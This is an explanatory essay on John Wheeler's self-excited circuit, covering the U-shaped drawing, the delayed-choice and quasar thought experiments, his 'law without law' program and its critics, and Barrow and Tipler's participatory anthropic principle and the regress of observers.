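# Wheeler's self-excited circuit: the universe as a U observing its own past

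## The U-shaped drawing and the experiment behind it

The self-excited circuit is a picture of the universe that the American physicist John Archibald Wheeler (1911–2008) developed in the 1970s. In it, the universe gives rise to observers, and their observations make the universe real, including the times before any observer existed. Wheeler had by then worked for two decades on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravitation, and he is better known for popularizing the term "black hole". In *John Wheeler, relativity, and quantum information*, Misner, Thorne and Zurek (2009), three physicists from his circle, list the self-excited circuit among his coinages, describe it as "shaping the past from the present" and call it influential but speculative. Wheeler explained the idea with a drawing of the letter U and supported it with an experiment on single particles of light.

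### The drawing

The drawing is a capital U. Time runs along its stroke, and the thickness of the stroke represents the size of the universe. The stroke starts thin at the upper right, when the universe is young, and thickens around the loop to the upper left, where it ends in a large circle with an eye inside. The eye looks back across the gap at the universe's first days.

In the caption to the drawing in *Law Without Law* (1983), Wheeler describes a universe that starts small, grows, and in time gives rise to observer-participancy, his term for the part that choosing and making a measurement play in what can be said to have happened. Observer-participancy, he writes, in turn gives "tangible reality" to even the earliest days of the universe.

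Wheeler was more guarded when he described the drawing aloud in December 1996. In that recording, *Wheeler's drawing of the big U* (Wheeler, 2008), he called it "a picture to inspire thought" and added that it does not record an experiment or a formula. He also separated two ideas that the drawing combines. The first, from ordinary astronomy, is that radiation from the very early universe reaches us today, so the eye really can look back. The second is that looking helps bring the universe into being, which he said holds to the extent that the act of observing plays some part when people call the things they see real.

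The term "self-excited" comes from electrical engineering. A generator produces current by moving a coil of wire through a magnetic field. In many machines the field comes from an electromagnet, and engineers call supplying the electromagnet's current "excitation". A self-excited generator feeds part of its own output back into its electromagnet. It can start because the iron keeps a little magnetism from earlier use. Turning the coil in this weak field produces a small current, which strengthens the magnet, which in turn increases the current, until the iron can't be magnetized any further. In Wheeler's analogy the universe is the generator, observers are part of its output, and their observations are the current fed back into the magnet.

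The analogy with a generator is loose in two ways. A generator needs leftover magnetism to start and an engine to turn its shaft, whereas Wheeler wanted a universe that came out of nothing, with "neither structure, nor law, nor plan" beforehand. A generator's current also strengthens the magnet only after it starts to flow, but the return path in the drawing runs from the eye to the beginning, against the usual order of time. Wheeler needed a physical basis for that path, and in the caption he pointed to the delayed-choice experiment, in which the experimenter decides what to measure about a photon after it has entered the apparatus.

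### Where the drawing appeared

Wheeler drew the U for his students as well as for readers. One student, writing in Princeton Alumni Weekly, called the drawing "legendary" and wondered whether the letter was really the J of Wheeler's first name.

It is not settled which publication first carried the drawing. The earliest candidate is "Is Physics Legislated by Cosmogony?", a 1975 paper by Wheeler and Charles Patton. In *At Home in a Super-Copernican Cosmos*, Furlan and Puleio reproduce a drawing from that paper whose caption describes the universe as a "self-excited system" that comes into being by self-reference. Neither the caption nor their commentary mentions a letter or an eye, so the wording alone does not show that the drawing already had its later form. The U with the caption about tangible reality dates from 1980 at the latest. *Law Without Law* combines passages from four earlier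 texts, and the passage with the U comes from the 1980 text "Beyond the Black Hole".

Two other essays date from the same years. Wheeler gave "Genesis and Observership" as a lecture in 1975 and published it in 1977. "Frontiers of Time" came from lectures at Varenna, Italy, in 1977 and was published in 1979. Jaeger (2023), in *On Wheeler's Quantum Circuit*, quotes the statement in "Frontiers of Time" that the universe "is a self-excited circuit".

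Wheeler added the experiment to the picture gradually. In the 1975 caption, the participators "give meaning to the universe", and there is no mention of an experiment. "Genesis and Observership" already describes a related experiment, in which an observer decides how to measure the polarization of photons (the direction in which their electric field oscillates) years after the photons set out. Wheeler published a paper on the delayed-choice experiment itself in 1978, and by 1980 the caption cited it and had "tangible reality" in place of "meaning".

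### Photons, amplitudes and registration

Light delivers its energy in indivisible portions called photons. In daily life they arrive in such numbers that nobody notices them singly. Wheeler estimated that a visitor's eye takes in 50,000 photons in one second from a dab of color in a Monet. The typical fluctuation is only 224, the square root of the total, so the dab looks steady. If an experimenter dims a source until only one photon at a time crosses the apparatus, the detector gives separate clicks at moments that no one can predict.

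Physicists describe the photon before detection by a wave function, which they use to calculate the probabilities of measurement results. It consists of amplitudes, one for each possibility. An amplitude is a complex number with a size and a phase, which is its position in a cycle, like that of a clock hand. The square of the size gives the probability. When a photon can reach the same detector by two paths and nothing records which one it took, physicists add the two amplitudes before squaring the size of the total. The amplitudes can reinforce or cancel each other depending on their relative phase, an effect called interference.

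The wave function covers several possible results until a detector clicks. Physicists then continue their calculations with a wave function that contains only the result they observed. They call this change collapse. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics treat collapse as a physical event, others treat it as a revision of what the physicist knows, and others do without it.

Wheeler took his vocabulary from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, under whom he had worked as a young man. In Bohr's usage, a phenomenon is a quantum event together with the whole experimental arrangement that registers it. Registration means an irreversible amplification into a lasting record, such as a blackened grain of silver bromide in a film or the triggering of a photodetector. Wheeler wrote, "No elementary phenomenon is a phenomenon until it is a registered (observed) phenomenon." He could not say how much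 amplification is enough. In a dialogue in the same essay, an imaginary questioner objects that any threshold looks arbitrary because every amplification factor is finite. Wheeler replies that physicists have yet to learn how to show that the choice of threshold makes no difference.

### One photon, two paths

In the experiment, a photon meets a half-silvered mirror, which transmits half of the light and reflects half. Two ordinary mirrors then steer the two paths, A and B, so that they cross. Two detectors stand beyond the crossing, placed so that light on path A runs straight on into detector 1 and light on path B into detector 2. The experimenter can insert a second half-silvered mirror at the crossing or leave it empty.

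At a half-silvered mirror the amplitude for each outgoing direction shrinks by a factor of √2, and reflection also turns its phase by a quarter of a cycle, which a factor of i expresses. Let φ be any further difference in phase between the paths, for instance from a small difference in length. Between the mirrors the amplitudes are then:

- path A: 1/√2
- path B: i·e^(iφ)/√2

Without the second half-silvered mirror, only path A leads to detector 1 and only path B leads to detector 2. Squaring the size of each amplitude gives a probability of 1/2 for each detector, whatever the value of φ.

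With the mirror in, each detector receives a contribution from both paths. At detector 1 the transmitted part of A contributes 1/2 and the reflected part of B contributes i × i·e^(iφ)/2, which is −e^(iφ)/2. The sum is (1 − e^(iφ))/2, and the square of its size is sin²(φ/2). At detector 2 the sum is i(1 + e^(iφ))/2, which gives cos²(φ/2). If the paths match exactly, φ is 0 and detector 1 never fires. For a million photons and perfect equipment the expected counts are these:

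| Second half-silvered mirror | φ | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | any value | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| In | 0° | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| In | 60° | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| In | 90° | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| In | 180° | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The even counts vary by about 500 either way from run to run. At φ = 90° the counts are the same with or without the mirror, so a single setting proves little. The evidence for interference comes from how the counts change as the experimenter varies φ.

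If every photon went by A alone or by B alone, the second half-silvered mirror would send half of them to detector 1 at every φ. Detector 1 never fires at φ = 0, which rules this account out. Yet with the second mirror removed, exactly one detector fires for each photon, which naturally suggests that the photon came by the corresponding path. Einstein thought it unreasonable that a photon should travel by one route and also by both. Bohr answered that these are two different experiments and that nobody can perform both on the same photon. The apparatus can show one feature of nature or the complementary one, and the experimenter's choice of measurement affects what there is to find.

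### The choice at the last moment

In Wheeler's version, the experimenter inserts or removes the second half-silvered mirror in the last picosecond, after the photon has done its traveling. This rules out the explanation that the photon adjusts to the apparatus on entering it, going both ways if the mirror is in place and one way if it is not. Light covers about a third of a millimeter in a picosecond, while the whole flight in a laboratory version might be thirty meters long and take a tenth of a microsecond.

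Quantum mechanics gives the same counts as before, and the calculation shows why. The two amplitudes between the mirrors depend on the first half-silvered mirror and on the lengths of the paths. The second one enters only at the crossing, where it determines whether the amplitudes combine or go their separate ways. While the photon is in flight its wave function is therefore the same in both cases:

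ψ = (A + i·e^(iφ)·B)/√2

Here A and B stand for "photon on path A" and "photon on path B". A later choice does not change this expression, and no term in the calculation represents an influence going backward from the crossing to the entrance.

The experiment seems to reverse the order of time when people describe the photon's route. If they say it took one path when the mirror is out and both when it is in, they make its history depend on a decision made after the photon travelled. Wheeler claimed only that moving the mirror unavoidably affects what we have "a right to say" about the photon's past, and that it is a mistake to speak of its route at all before it is registered. Physicists still dispute whether this limit on what we can say is also a fact about the past.

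### The quasar version

The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the apparatus, and Wheeler proposed a version of the experiment on an astronomical scale. In 1979 astronomers had described a pair of quasars, very bright and distant sources of light, catalogued as 0957+561. The two appear six seconds of arc apart, about a three-hundredth of the width of the full moon, and many observers soon came to regard them as two images of a single quasar. A galaxy lies roughly a quarter of the way from us to the quasar, and its gravity bends the light passing on either side so that both beams reach the Earth. Wheeler estimated that the two paths were perhaps 50,000 light years apart where they passed the galaxy.

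The galaxy thus replaces the first half-silvered mirror and the two mirrors that steer the paths together. At the telescope, a filter passes only a narrow band of wavelengths, which gives wave trains long enough for interference. A lens then feeds the two images into two optical fibers. One fiber contains a delay loop to compensate for the difference in path length, so that the waves meet in step. The astronomer either inserts a half-silvered mirror where the fibers cross or leaves it out, and a counter sits beyond each fiber. Wheeler imagined spending the day thinking about which to do, deciding at nightfall, and then waiting perhaps an hour for the first photon, since the filter keeps the counting rate low.

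Without the half-silvered mirror, which counter clicks indicates, in what Wheeler called "a bad way of speaking", which side of the galaxy the photon passed. With the mirror in and the waves in step, every photon goes to the same counter, as in the φ = 0 row of the table. The design is impractical. Astronomers have since found that the two images arrive about 417 days apart, so the delay loop would have to hold the light for more than a year without spoiling its phase. The thought experiment assumes only that quantum mechanics holds over such distances.

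The light passed the galaxy billions of years before the astronomer chose how to measure it. Wheeler wrote that, in a loose sense, our choice tonight settles which route the photon took, although its journey is already over. He immediately corrected this wording, because the photon has no route for us to decide, and there is no phenomenon until a counter fires. He still held that a setting chosen tonight determines what anyone may say about light that left its source before there was life in the universe, and he interpreted the eye looking back in the drawing in that sense.

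## Wheeler's case that observers help make the universe

The quasar experiment concerns what an astronomer may say about old light. Wheeler reached his much larger claim about the universe by combining the experiment with a conclusion he had already drawn from the theory of gravitation, that space, time and physical law had a beginning and so must rest on something more basic. He proposed that this more basic thing is the act of registration, in which something indefinite becomes definite.

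### Why law needs an origin

General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. In 1965 and 1966 Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that the theory leads to singularities, points of infinite curvature, both in collapsing stars and in the universe as a whole. Wheeler came to treat these as real ends of space and time. Physicists state their laws in terms of space and time, so he concluded that the laws can't be more permanent than space and time themselves. He compared spacetime with cloth because both seem continuous in everyday use, but their edges show most clearly that they aren't.

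Black holes gave Wheeler a further reason. *How John Wheeler lost his faith in the law* (Blum and Furlan, 2022) traces it to the conservation of baryon number, the rule that the number of protons, neutrons and related particles, minus their antiparticles, never changes. By the late 1960s physicists were finding that a black hole keeps only the mass, electric charge and angular momentum of whatever falls in, so nobody outside can determine its baryon number, even in principle. Wheeler called the rule "transcended" rather than violated, because the quantity it refers to no longer has a definite meaning.

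Gravitational collapse does not imply lawlessness, as Blum and Furlan stress. Many physicists expected, and still expect, a quantum theory of gravity to replace the singularities with something lawful. In 1967 Bryce DeWitt published an equation for such a theory and used it to argue that collapsing matter could bounce back. Wheeler rejected this solution because the equation did not allow changes in how space is connected or how many dimensions it has, and he wanted a theory that did. Someone who does not share that aim can accept what general relativity predicts about collapse and still look for deeper laws.

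Wheeler thought particles, fields and mathematics were unsuitable as ultimate building material, since none of them can come into being or fade away. He also considered the vacuum of physics unsuitable, because it already has geometry and fluctuations. He wanted a process of creation that is still going on and that physicists can study.

### The game with no word

Wheeler found it in Bohr's rule that there is no phenomenon before registration. A quantum event looked to him like an act of creation because nobody can observe what happens within it. If an experimenter places an extra detector partway along a photon's path, that detector may register the photon, but this creates a different phenomenon instead of revealing the inside of the original one. In *World as self-synthesized by quantum networking*, Wheeler (1988) compared the photon to a "great smoky dragon", with a sharp tail at the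 source, sharp teeth at the detector and only smoke in between.

His best-known illustration is a party game. In ordinary Twenty Questions, one player leaves the room, the others agree on a word, and the player has twenty yes-or-no questions to find it. In Wheeler's story, the others agree not to choose a word, without telling him. Each of them can answer as he pleases, so long as he has in mind some word that fits his own answer and all the answers before it. The answers come quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Finally the player asks whether the word is "cloud", and someone says yes.

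In *Law Without Law*, Wheeler draws five parallels with physics:

| In the game | In quantum physics |
|---|---|
| No word is waiting in the room. | No position or momentum of the electron is waiting for a measurement. |
| Questions and answers bring the word into being step by step. | Experiments bring the information about the electron into being step by step. |
| Different questions would have led to a different word. | Different measurements, or the same ones in another order, would have led to a different story about the electron. |
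| The player chooses the questions but not the answers. | The experimenter chooses the measurement but can't predict the result. |
| Every answer must fit some word. | Observers must be able to tell each other their results and check them. |

He also admitted that the game has few players and soon ends, whereas observation goes on and nobody can say exactly where the community of observers begins or stops. Another difference, which he did not list, is that the players share a vocabulary and a rule of consistency before anyone asks a question, whereas Wheeler wanted a universe that starts with neither.

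### The past as theory

The quasar version of delayed choice applies Bohr's rule to light emitted before life existed. Wheeler concluded that "the 'past' is theory" and that it exists only in the records of the present. He pictured what people call reality as a few iron posts of observation, with the gaps between them filled by a papier-mâché of imagination and theory.

Wheeler applied this idea to the relic photons from the hot early universe, which people ordinarily assume existed long before anyone could detect them. He called a photon a phenomenon only when a telescope catches it, and telescopes miss far more photons than they catch. When the imaginary questioner in his essay asks whether he denies that the rest are real, he answers that he does not, but that their reality is "of a paler and more theoretic hue".

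Wheeler treated large objects differently. A tree that falls unseen leaves marks on the ground, displaced soil and perhaps a sound recording, so an investigator can check the fall as thoroughly as he likes. So many quanta take part that the choice of how to observe them can hardly influence the event. Wheeler also followed Bohr in requiring that people be able to communicate a result in plain language before it counts as an observation, so observers do not each have a private past.

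This concession narrows the argument, because most of what people mean by the past, such as the formation of the Earth, consists of events on the scale of the tree or larger. Delayed choice alone gives observers no role in these events. To include them, Wheeler had to suppose that large things are themselves built out of elementary acts of registration.

### Laws from lawless events

Wheeler asked whether billions upon billions of acts of observer-participancy are the foundation of everything. He admitted that physicists were about as far as they could be from knowing enough to answer, but he took the question seriously because physics already contains laws that arise from disorder.

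In a box of gas, each molecule moves independently of the others, yet the gas divides almost evenly between the two halves. For N molecules, the number on the left typically differs from N/2 by √N/2. With 100 molecules, that is 5, or one in twenty. With 10²⁰ molecules, it is 5 billion, which is only one part in 20 billion of the gas, so an engineer can treat the division as exactly even. Wheeler suggested that every law of physics might be a statistical regularity of this kind, including the laws that govern the molecules.

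Wheeler took a second model from biology. The astronomer John Herschel had dismissed Darwin's theory as "the law of higgledy-piggledy", but Wheeler used the phrase with approval, because chance mutation and natural selection had produced the order of plants and animals. In *On recognizing ‘law without law’*, Wheeler (1983) wrote that higgledy-piggledy plus a regulating principle gives a law of physics. He called the program "law without law".

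### Whether chance needs a law first

Statistics of this kind seem to need laws of their own. The calculation for the gas assumes that each molecule is equally likely to be in either of two places and moves independently of the others. Photons divide evenly between the two detectors only because each photon has a probability of 1/2 of reaching either one. Without a fixed set of outcomes and stable probabilities, a large number of events would give no reason to expect any regularity, but a list of possible outcomes with a rule for their probabilities is already a law.

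The physicist David Deutsch examined Wheeler's program in *On Wheeler's notion of "law without law" in physics* (1986). According to *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (Caprara and Vulpiani, 2018), he asked whether the regulating principles are analytic (true by logic alone) or synthetic (claims about the world that could have been false). Neither answer suits Wheeler, because a truth of logic holds in every possible world and so can't explain why this world has the laws it has, while a principle that could have been false is itself a law whose origin needs explaining. Deutsch rewrote Wheeler's sum more modestly, with stochastic laws (laws of chance) leading to approximate deterministic laws.

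Caprara and Vulpiani show with a model by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam how much depends on the law of chance. Wheeler had marveled that "stupid molecules", sharing out energy at random, end up obeying Boltzmann's law, by which the number of molecules falls off exponentially as energy rises. In Ulam's model two randomly chosen particles collide, pool their energies and divide the total by a random fraction X:

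- new energy of particle 1 = X · (E₁ + E₂)
- new energy of particle 2 = (1 − X) · (E₁ + E₂)

If every value of X between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the energies come to follow Boltzmann's law whatever their starting values. If X is always 1/2, every particle ends up with the same energy. In simulations with 50,000 particles and 500,000 collisions, values of X spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 produced a third curve. Random sharing therefore gives Boltzmann's law only for certain distributions of X. The model also assumes that collisions conserve energy, which is itself a law.

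Wheeler sometimes put his view as "there is no law except the law that there is no law". Nesteruk (2013), in *A "Participatory Universe" of J. A. Wheeler as an Intentional Correlate*, replies that physics would be impossible if laws could change without limit, because nobody could order their experience. But he finds a limit in Wheeler's scheme, since the changes must eventually produce a world with observers. This requirement rules out universes without observers, but it does not explain how random events would produce a stable law in any of the remaining ones.

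Steven Weinberg, who knew Wheeler as a teacher and friend, objected that a world without law would still need "metalaws" to describe how observations impose regularities on nature, and that quantum mechanics would be one of them. Blum and Furlan think this misreads Wheeler. He used "the quantum principle" to mean the relation between an observer and what he observes, not the equations of quantum mechanics. Their defense answers the charge that Wheeler assumed the equations at the outset, but not the objection about statistics, because dividing observer from observed does not by itself fix any probabilities.

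Wheeler tried to show how structure could arise from almost nothing. His example was the mathematical identity that the boundary of a boundary is zero. The boundary of a cube consists of six square faces. Tracing the edges of every face in the same direction, as seen from outside, covers each edge of the cube twice, in opposite directions, so everything cancels. Wheeler pointed out that the same identity in four dimensions guarantees the conservation of energy and momentum in Einstein's theory, and that electromagnetism and the theory of the strong nuclear force use it too. Because the identity is true by logic alone, he could hope that nearly all of physics rests on almost nothing. But he conceded that each theory also has "a residue of machinery" that gives it its particular form. In gravitation the residue is the curvature of spacetime. He listed how to reconcile structure with the absence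 of any starting structure as an unsolved puzzle.

He also had a partial answer about probabilities. Quantum theory obtains them by squaring amplitudes, and Wheeler credited William Wootters, who built on R. A. Fisher's work in population genetics, with showing why amplitudes are a natural quantity. In an example with two tribes, 67.3% of one have grey eyes and 32.7% blue, and the other has these proportions reversed. In a second pair of tribes, 75% of each have brown eyes, while 20.7% have grey and 4.3% blue in one tribe and the reverse in the other. The percentages differ much less in the second pair, yet a sample of sixteen people distinguishes the tribes about equally well in both pairs. The square roots of the percentages reflect this. If they are used as the coordinates of an arrow for each tribe, the angle between the two arrows is about 20 degrees in both pairs.

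That explains why square roots of probabilities are useful for telling populations apart. But the example presupposes probabilities, because the tribes have fixed proportions of eye color from the start. Wheeler also cited Ernst Stueckelberg's argument that quantum amplitudes must be complex numbers, but that argument starts from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which is already part of quantum theory. The objection therefore stands, because Wheeler gave reasons to think that a few laws could produce many more but did not show how laws could arise without any to start from.

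### How the circuit closes

If acts of registration built space, time, law and matter, these would in turn give rise to the observers who carry out the registrations. Wheeler saw this circularity as an advantage. A linear explanation of the world either stops at something inexplicable or continues through endless levels. Wheeler found both unacceptable and thought a closed circuit was the only alternative. He acknowledged that the comparison with life fails here, because life had chemistry to build on and the universe had nothing.

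Wheeler's circuit closes only if observers appear, so their arrival can't be left to luck. In their 1975 paper, Patton and Wheeler proposed that a universe does not come into being unless the accidents of evolution are guaranteed to produce a community of observers at some stage. The paper compares evolution to a general who may move his troops by throwing dice but "is shot if he loses the battle". Wheeler sent the paper to the biologist Max Delbrück, who objected that brains evolved to help their owners survive in the water, in the trees and in the cave, not to invent quantum mechanics. Wheeler's reply is lost. Blum and Furlan judge that the conflict between blind evolution and a guaranteed result was never resolved.

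### Wheeler's tests

Wheeler said the picture must be rejected if it can't account for the building of law, of spacetime as part of law, and of substance out of law. He set no deadline for such an account, so its absence so far does not refute the picture.

Wheeler proposed two tests in *Law Without Law*. The one he thought more likely to become feasible was to show that quantum theory must take the form it does because everything needs some way to come into existence. A successful derivation would also answer the objection about statistics, since it would have to yield the probability rule. Wheeler still set this as a goal in his 1989 essay *Information, Physics, Quantum*.

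Nobody has reached this goal. Jaeger notes that physicists have since looked for axioms about information on which to base quantum theory, and some of these efforts have recovered its mathematics. But their starting points differ from Wheeler's. Lucien Hardy's 2001 derivation takes as its first axiom that the relative frequencies of measurement results settle down to fixed values, which is what Wheeler's program has to explain. Deutsch (2002), in *It from Qubit*, argues that no one will ever derive the physical world from information, because people know which operations count as computing and which tasks count as simple only through the laws of physics.

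The other test is Wheeler's prediction that every law, "pushed to the extreme", will turn out to be statistical and approximate. He considered no prediction more critical. It is easier to confirm than to refute, because a clear breakdown of a law that physicists now regard as exact would support him, but a law that holds to twenty decimal places might still fail at the twenty-first.

In 1988 Wheeler also proposed to calculate how many bits, or yes-or-no answers, all past and future observers could collect, and to compare the total with the number needed to support everything that people call existence. He gave neither number. He recognized that the observations made so far are far too few to build a universe, so he relied on those still to come, over billions of years in which life spreads through space. He assumed, when considering how many bits observers could collect, that the universe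 would one day contract and heat up, and that the exchange of information would speed up enormously until just before the end.

### A universe without a crunch

That ending, the big crunch, had been part of Wheeler's thinking since the 1950s. He believed that the inertia of bodies comes from the rest of the matter in the universe and that this required space to be closed, meaning that a traveler who kept going straight would eventually return to the starting point. Blum and Furlan report that in 1958 he considered it part of Einstein's theory itself that the universe is closed and that the equations contain no cosmological constant, a term that can act as a repulsion. Together, these assumptions imply that the expansion must stop and reverse.

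In 1998 two teams of astronomers studying exploding stars found that the universe's expansion is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a positive cosmological constant, which Wheeler had excluded. With a large enough constant, even a closed universe expands forever, and a crunch would now require the repulsion to fade or change sign.

The discovery removes one of the three places where Wheeler thought time ends. The big bang and black holes remain, and the big bang is enough for his claim that the laws had an origin. His 1972 statement that the framework falls down for every law of physics is harder to defend, because he based it on the collapse of the whole universe, and a black hole leaves the laws in force outside it. The discovery weakens the bit count most, because in an accelerating universe matter thins out and cools, and most of the galaxies we can see are already too far away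 for any signal sent today to reach them.

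## Barrow and Tipler's participatory principle and the question of who observes

In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, Barrow and Tipler (1986) called Wheeler's idea the participatory anthropic principle and placed it among several claims that connect the properties of the universe with the existence of observers. John Barrow was an astronomer at the University of Sussex, and Frank Tipler was a mathematical physicist at Tulane University. Wheeler wrote the foreword, and Barrow and Tipler say in their preface that they would never have finished the book without his prodding.

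### The weak and strong principles

According to the weak anthropic principle, we can observe only conditions that allowed beings like us to evolve (p. 16). Barrow and Tipler apply it to the size of the universe. Carbon forms inside stars, which take roughly ten billion years to produce it and scatter it into space. The edge of the observable universe moves outward at the speed of light, so carbon-based astronomers must find a universe at least ten billion light years in extent (p. 18). The principle corrects for a bias in what we can see, and Barrow and Tipler consider it uncontroversial.

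The strong anthropic principle, which goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter in 1974, holds that the universe must have properties that allow life to develop in it at some stage (p. 21). It rules out a lifeless, unobserved universe, which the weak principle allows. Defenders of the strong principle point to the constants of physics, such as the strength of gravity, because changing them would usually leave a universe without nuclei, atoms or stars (p. 20). This shows how unusual a life-permitting universe is among the imaginable ones, but not why a universe would have to be of this kind.

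On p. 22 Barrow and Tipler offer three ways to understand the "must":

- Only one universe is possible, and it was designed to produce and sustain observers.
- "Observers are necessary to bring the Universe into being."
- Our universe could not exist without an ensemble of other, different universes.

Barrow and Tipler consider the designed universe a religious idea that nobody can prove or refute. The claim about observers reminds them of George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that to be is to be perceived, but they think quantum mechanics gives it physical content. They credit Wheeler with the name "Participatory Anthropic Principle". On p. 470, however, they write that he calls such a cosmos a "Participatory Universe", "hence our definition", so they may have added the word "anthropic" themselves.

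### What the new name changes

Wheeler's argument started from measurement. As a version of the strong anthropic principle, his idea has to explain why the universe permits life, and for that it needs a longer argument:

1. A universe comes into being only through acts of observation.
2. Only living beings carry out such acts.
3. Every universe that comes into being therefore has properties that allow life.

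This would supply the missing reason for the "must". But the delayed-choice experiment bears only on the role of observation. It doesn't support the premise that observers must be alive, since a random-number generator can determine whether the mirror goes in, and a computer can store the counts while the laboratory is empty.

Wheeler had connected the two subjects himself. In "Genesis and Observership", as Jaeger reports, he adopted the physicist Robert Dicke's argument about carbon and size and concluded that the universe is as big as it is "Because we are here!" In his foreword to the 1986 book, he wrote that "The universe is adapted to man". Yet he mentioned neither quantum theory nor the participatory principle there, and he left readers to judge the status of the anthropic principle. In "How Come the Quantum?", a paper from the same year, Wheeler listed questions that his own model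 had to answer. One was how it would "differ totally from the familiar anthropic principle" on the values of the constants. The new name therefore fits his hope that a universe has to produce observers, but it obscures where his argument came from and how far he wanted to separate it from arguments about constants.

### The cat and the regress of observers

Barrow and Tipler turn to measurement in chapter 7, where they ask what brings about collapse. They begin with a thought experiment by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger (pp. 465–466). A cat sits in a steel chamber with a trace of radioactive material, which has an even chance of producing a decay within an hour. If an atom decays, a Geiger counter triggers a hammer that breaks a flask of poison. After an hour, if nothing has caused a collapse, the wave function is:

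ψ = (cat dead + cat alive)/√2

Suppose a person now opens the chamber. If quantum theory applies to people as well as cats, looking does not remove either possibility. It only links each state of the cat to a state of the person:

ψ = (cat dead, person sees it dead + cat alive, person sees it alive)/√2

The physicist Eugene Wigner thought this could not be right. In Barrow and Tipler's version of his argument (pp. 467–468), a friend asks the person what happened to the cat. If the question caused the collapse, the person was in both states until then. But when asked what they had seen before the question, they say the cat was already alive, or already dead. Wigner found it absurd that a conscious being would have been "in a state of suspended animation" before answering. He concluded that consciousness ends the superposition and that the usual equations of quantum mechanics fail for conscious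 beings.

Hugh Everett, who had been Wheeler's student, pointed out that the problem doesn't stop there. If it is doubtful whether one observer can collapse a wave function, it is equally doubtful whether a friend who observes the observer can, and so on without end. Barrow and Tipler see only five ways out (p. 468):

- Only one mind exists.
- Any conscious being can collapse a wave function.
- A community of conscious beings does so collectively.
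- An ultimate observer does so for everyone.
- Wave functions never collapse.

Barrow and Tipler leave out an option that they attribute to Wheeler two pages earlier, namely that the Geiger counter is the true observer. If its irreversible click completes the measurement, the cat is never in two states and the regress does not start. Wheeler could not say how much amplification is enough, which is a problem for this option, but neither the cat argument nor the friend argument rules it out.

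Barrow and Tipler immediately dismiss the idea of a single mind, as Wigner did. Against the view that any conscious being can cause collapse, they cite the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony's objection that it does not explain why observers agree (p. 469). Two people photograph the cat at the same moment, carry their undeveloped films a light year apart and then develop them. Under relativity, if the two events are close enough in time, there is no fact about who developed their film first. Neither person can then have settled the result for both, yet the pictures match.

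The community was the option that interested Wheeler, because it might explain how the whole universe comes into being. He told Barrow and Tipler that he saw no way to make it mathematically precise. Shimony's films are a problem for this option too. The two people can compare their pictures only after one of them has traveled back or sent a signal, and by then the pictures already agree. Their conversation therefore only reveals the agreement, unless it also determines what the films showed before they talked. In his 1989 essay, Wheeler still considered it an open question how one world comes out of many observer-participants.

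### A last observation and the final principle

Barrow and Tipler describe a last observation of all history (pp. 470–471). They credit Martin Gardner, a columnist for Scientific American, with first noticing that Wheeler's reasoning might lead to an ultimate observer. In their sketch, a later observer joins two chains of observers into one by checking the results of both. More chains are joined, including those of intelligent species elsewhere, until a Final Observation takes in everything that anyone has ever recorded. One history becomes actual only at this Final Observation, which takes place at the final singularity if the universe collapses, or infinitely far in the future if it expands forever.

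Barrow and Tipler call this scenario "admittedly very vague" and offer it as an outline that someone could develop, without adopting it themselves. The scenario ends the regress only because the final observer stands outside the universe to which quantum theory applies, an exemption much like the one Wigner claimed for minds. It also requires that there be no event horizons, boundaries beyond which events stay forever out of an observer's reach. If the universe's expansion continues to accelerate, such horizons exist, and the chains can never all join.

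The sketch would also require consciousness to last as long as the universe, so it implies Barrow and Tipler's own final anthropic principle, that intelligent information-processing must come into existence and will then "never die out" (p. 23). Their argument for this principle, which does not rely on measurement, is that if life had to appear, it is hard to see why it should vanish before it has had any large-scale effect on the universe.

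The effect Barrow and Tipler have in mind is physical control. In his May 1986 review of the book for The New York Review of Books, Gardner describes how they expect intelligent, self-reproducing machines to colonize space until life controls all matter at an "Omega Point". Wheeler's observers contribute by registering quantum events, and his argument does not require them to be immortal. Barrow and Tipler also predict from their principle that the universe is closed and has a very special causal structure (p. 14). The accelerating expansion of the universe counts against this prediction, since the life they describe survives by using the energy of a final collapse.

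Gardner suggested renaming the final anthropic principle the "Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle", for its acronym. People who quote the joke against Wheeler misapply it, because Gardner discussed Wheeler's participatory principle separately.

### Why Barrow and Tipler prefer many worlds

The remaining way out of the regress is that wave functions never collapse. Everett proposed this in 1957, and physicists call it the many-worlds interpretation. Barrow and Tipler explain it with the spin of an electron, a property that a measurement along a given direction always finds either "up" or "down" (pp. 472–474). The measuring apparatus has a memory with three states: blank, "recorded up" and "recorded down". A good apparatus works like this:

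- (up, blank) becomes (up, recorded up)
- (down, blank) becomes (down, recorded down)

The equations of quantum mechanics are linear, so each part of a sum changes as it would on its own. If the electron starts in a combination of up and down with amplitudes a and b, the measurement gives:

(a·up + b·down, blank) becomes a·(up, recorded up) + b·(down, recorded down)

Nothing in the equations removes either record, so Everett's followers conclude that both are real. Each branch contains an apparatus with one definite record, and anyone who reads it becomes part of that branch. This also answers Shimony's question about agreement. If a second person checks the electron, there is one branch in which both people found "up", another in which both found "down", and none in which they disagree.

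Barrow and Tipler favor this view mainly because of cosmology. A physicist applying quantum theory to the whole universe can't appeal to an outside observer, and they think many worlds "appears to be necessary" to give a wave function of the universe any meaning (p. 13). In a passage that Gardner quotes, they call collapse "dynamically ridiculous" and expect many worlds to replace Bohr's interpretation as Copernicus's system replaced Ptolemy's. But they warn readers not to infer their personal beliefs from the book, since scientists often propose mutually exclusive explanations (p. 15).

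Gardner objected to the "horrendous price" of billions upon billions of splitting universes. Defenders also have to explain why an experimenter should expect one result more often than the other, since both occur whether a and b are equal or very different.

If the many-worlds interpretation is right, observation doesn't make one possibility real at the expense of the rest. Observers therefore bring nothing into being, and Wheeler's circuit has no return path from observers to the universe. They find themselves in branches that allow them to exist. This is close to reading the strong anthropic principle as a claim about an ensemble of universes, a reading Barrow and Tipler connect with many worlds (p. 22). Wheeler at first supported Everett's theory but had withdrawn his support by 1986.

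### What Wheeler meant by an observer

Barrow and Tipler describe Wheeler's observer in two ways. On p. 466, they say Wheeler defends the view that the Geiger counter completes a measurement. On p. 470, where they explain his participatory universe, they suggest that everything may come into existence through "observations made at some point in time by conscious beings".

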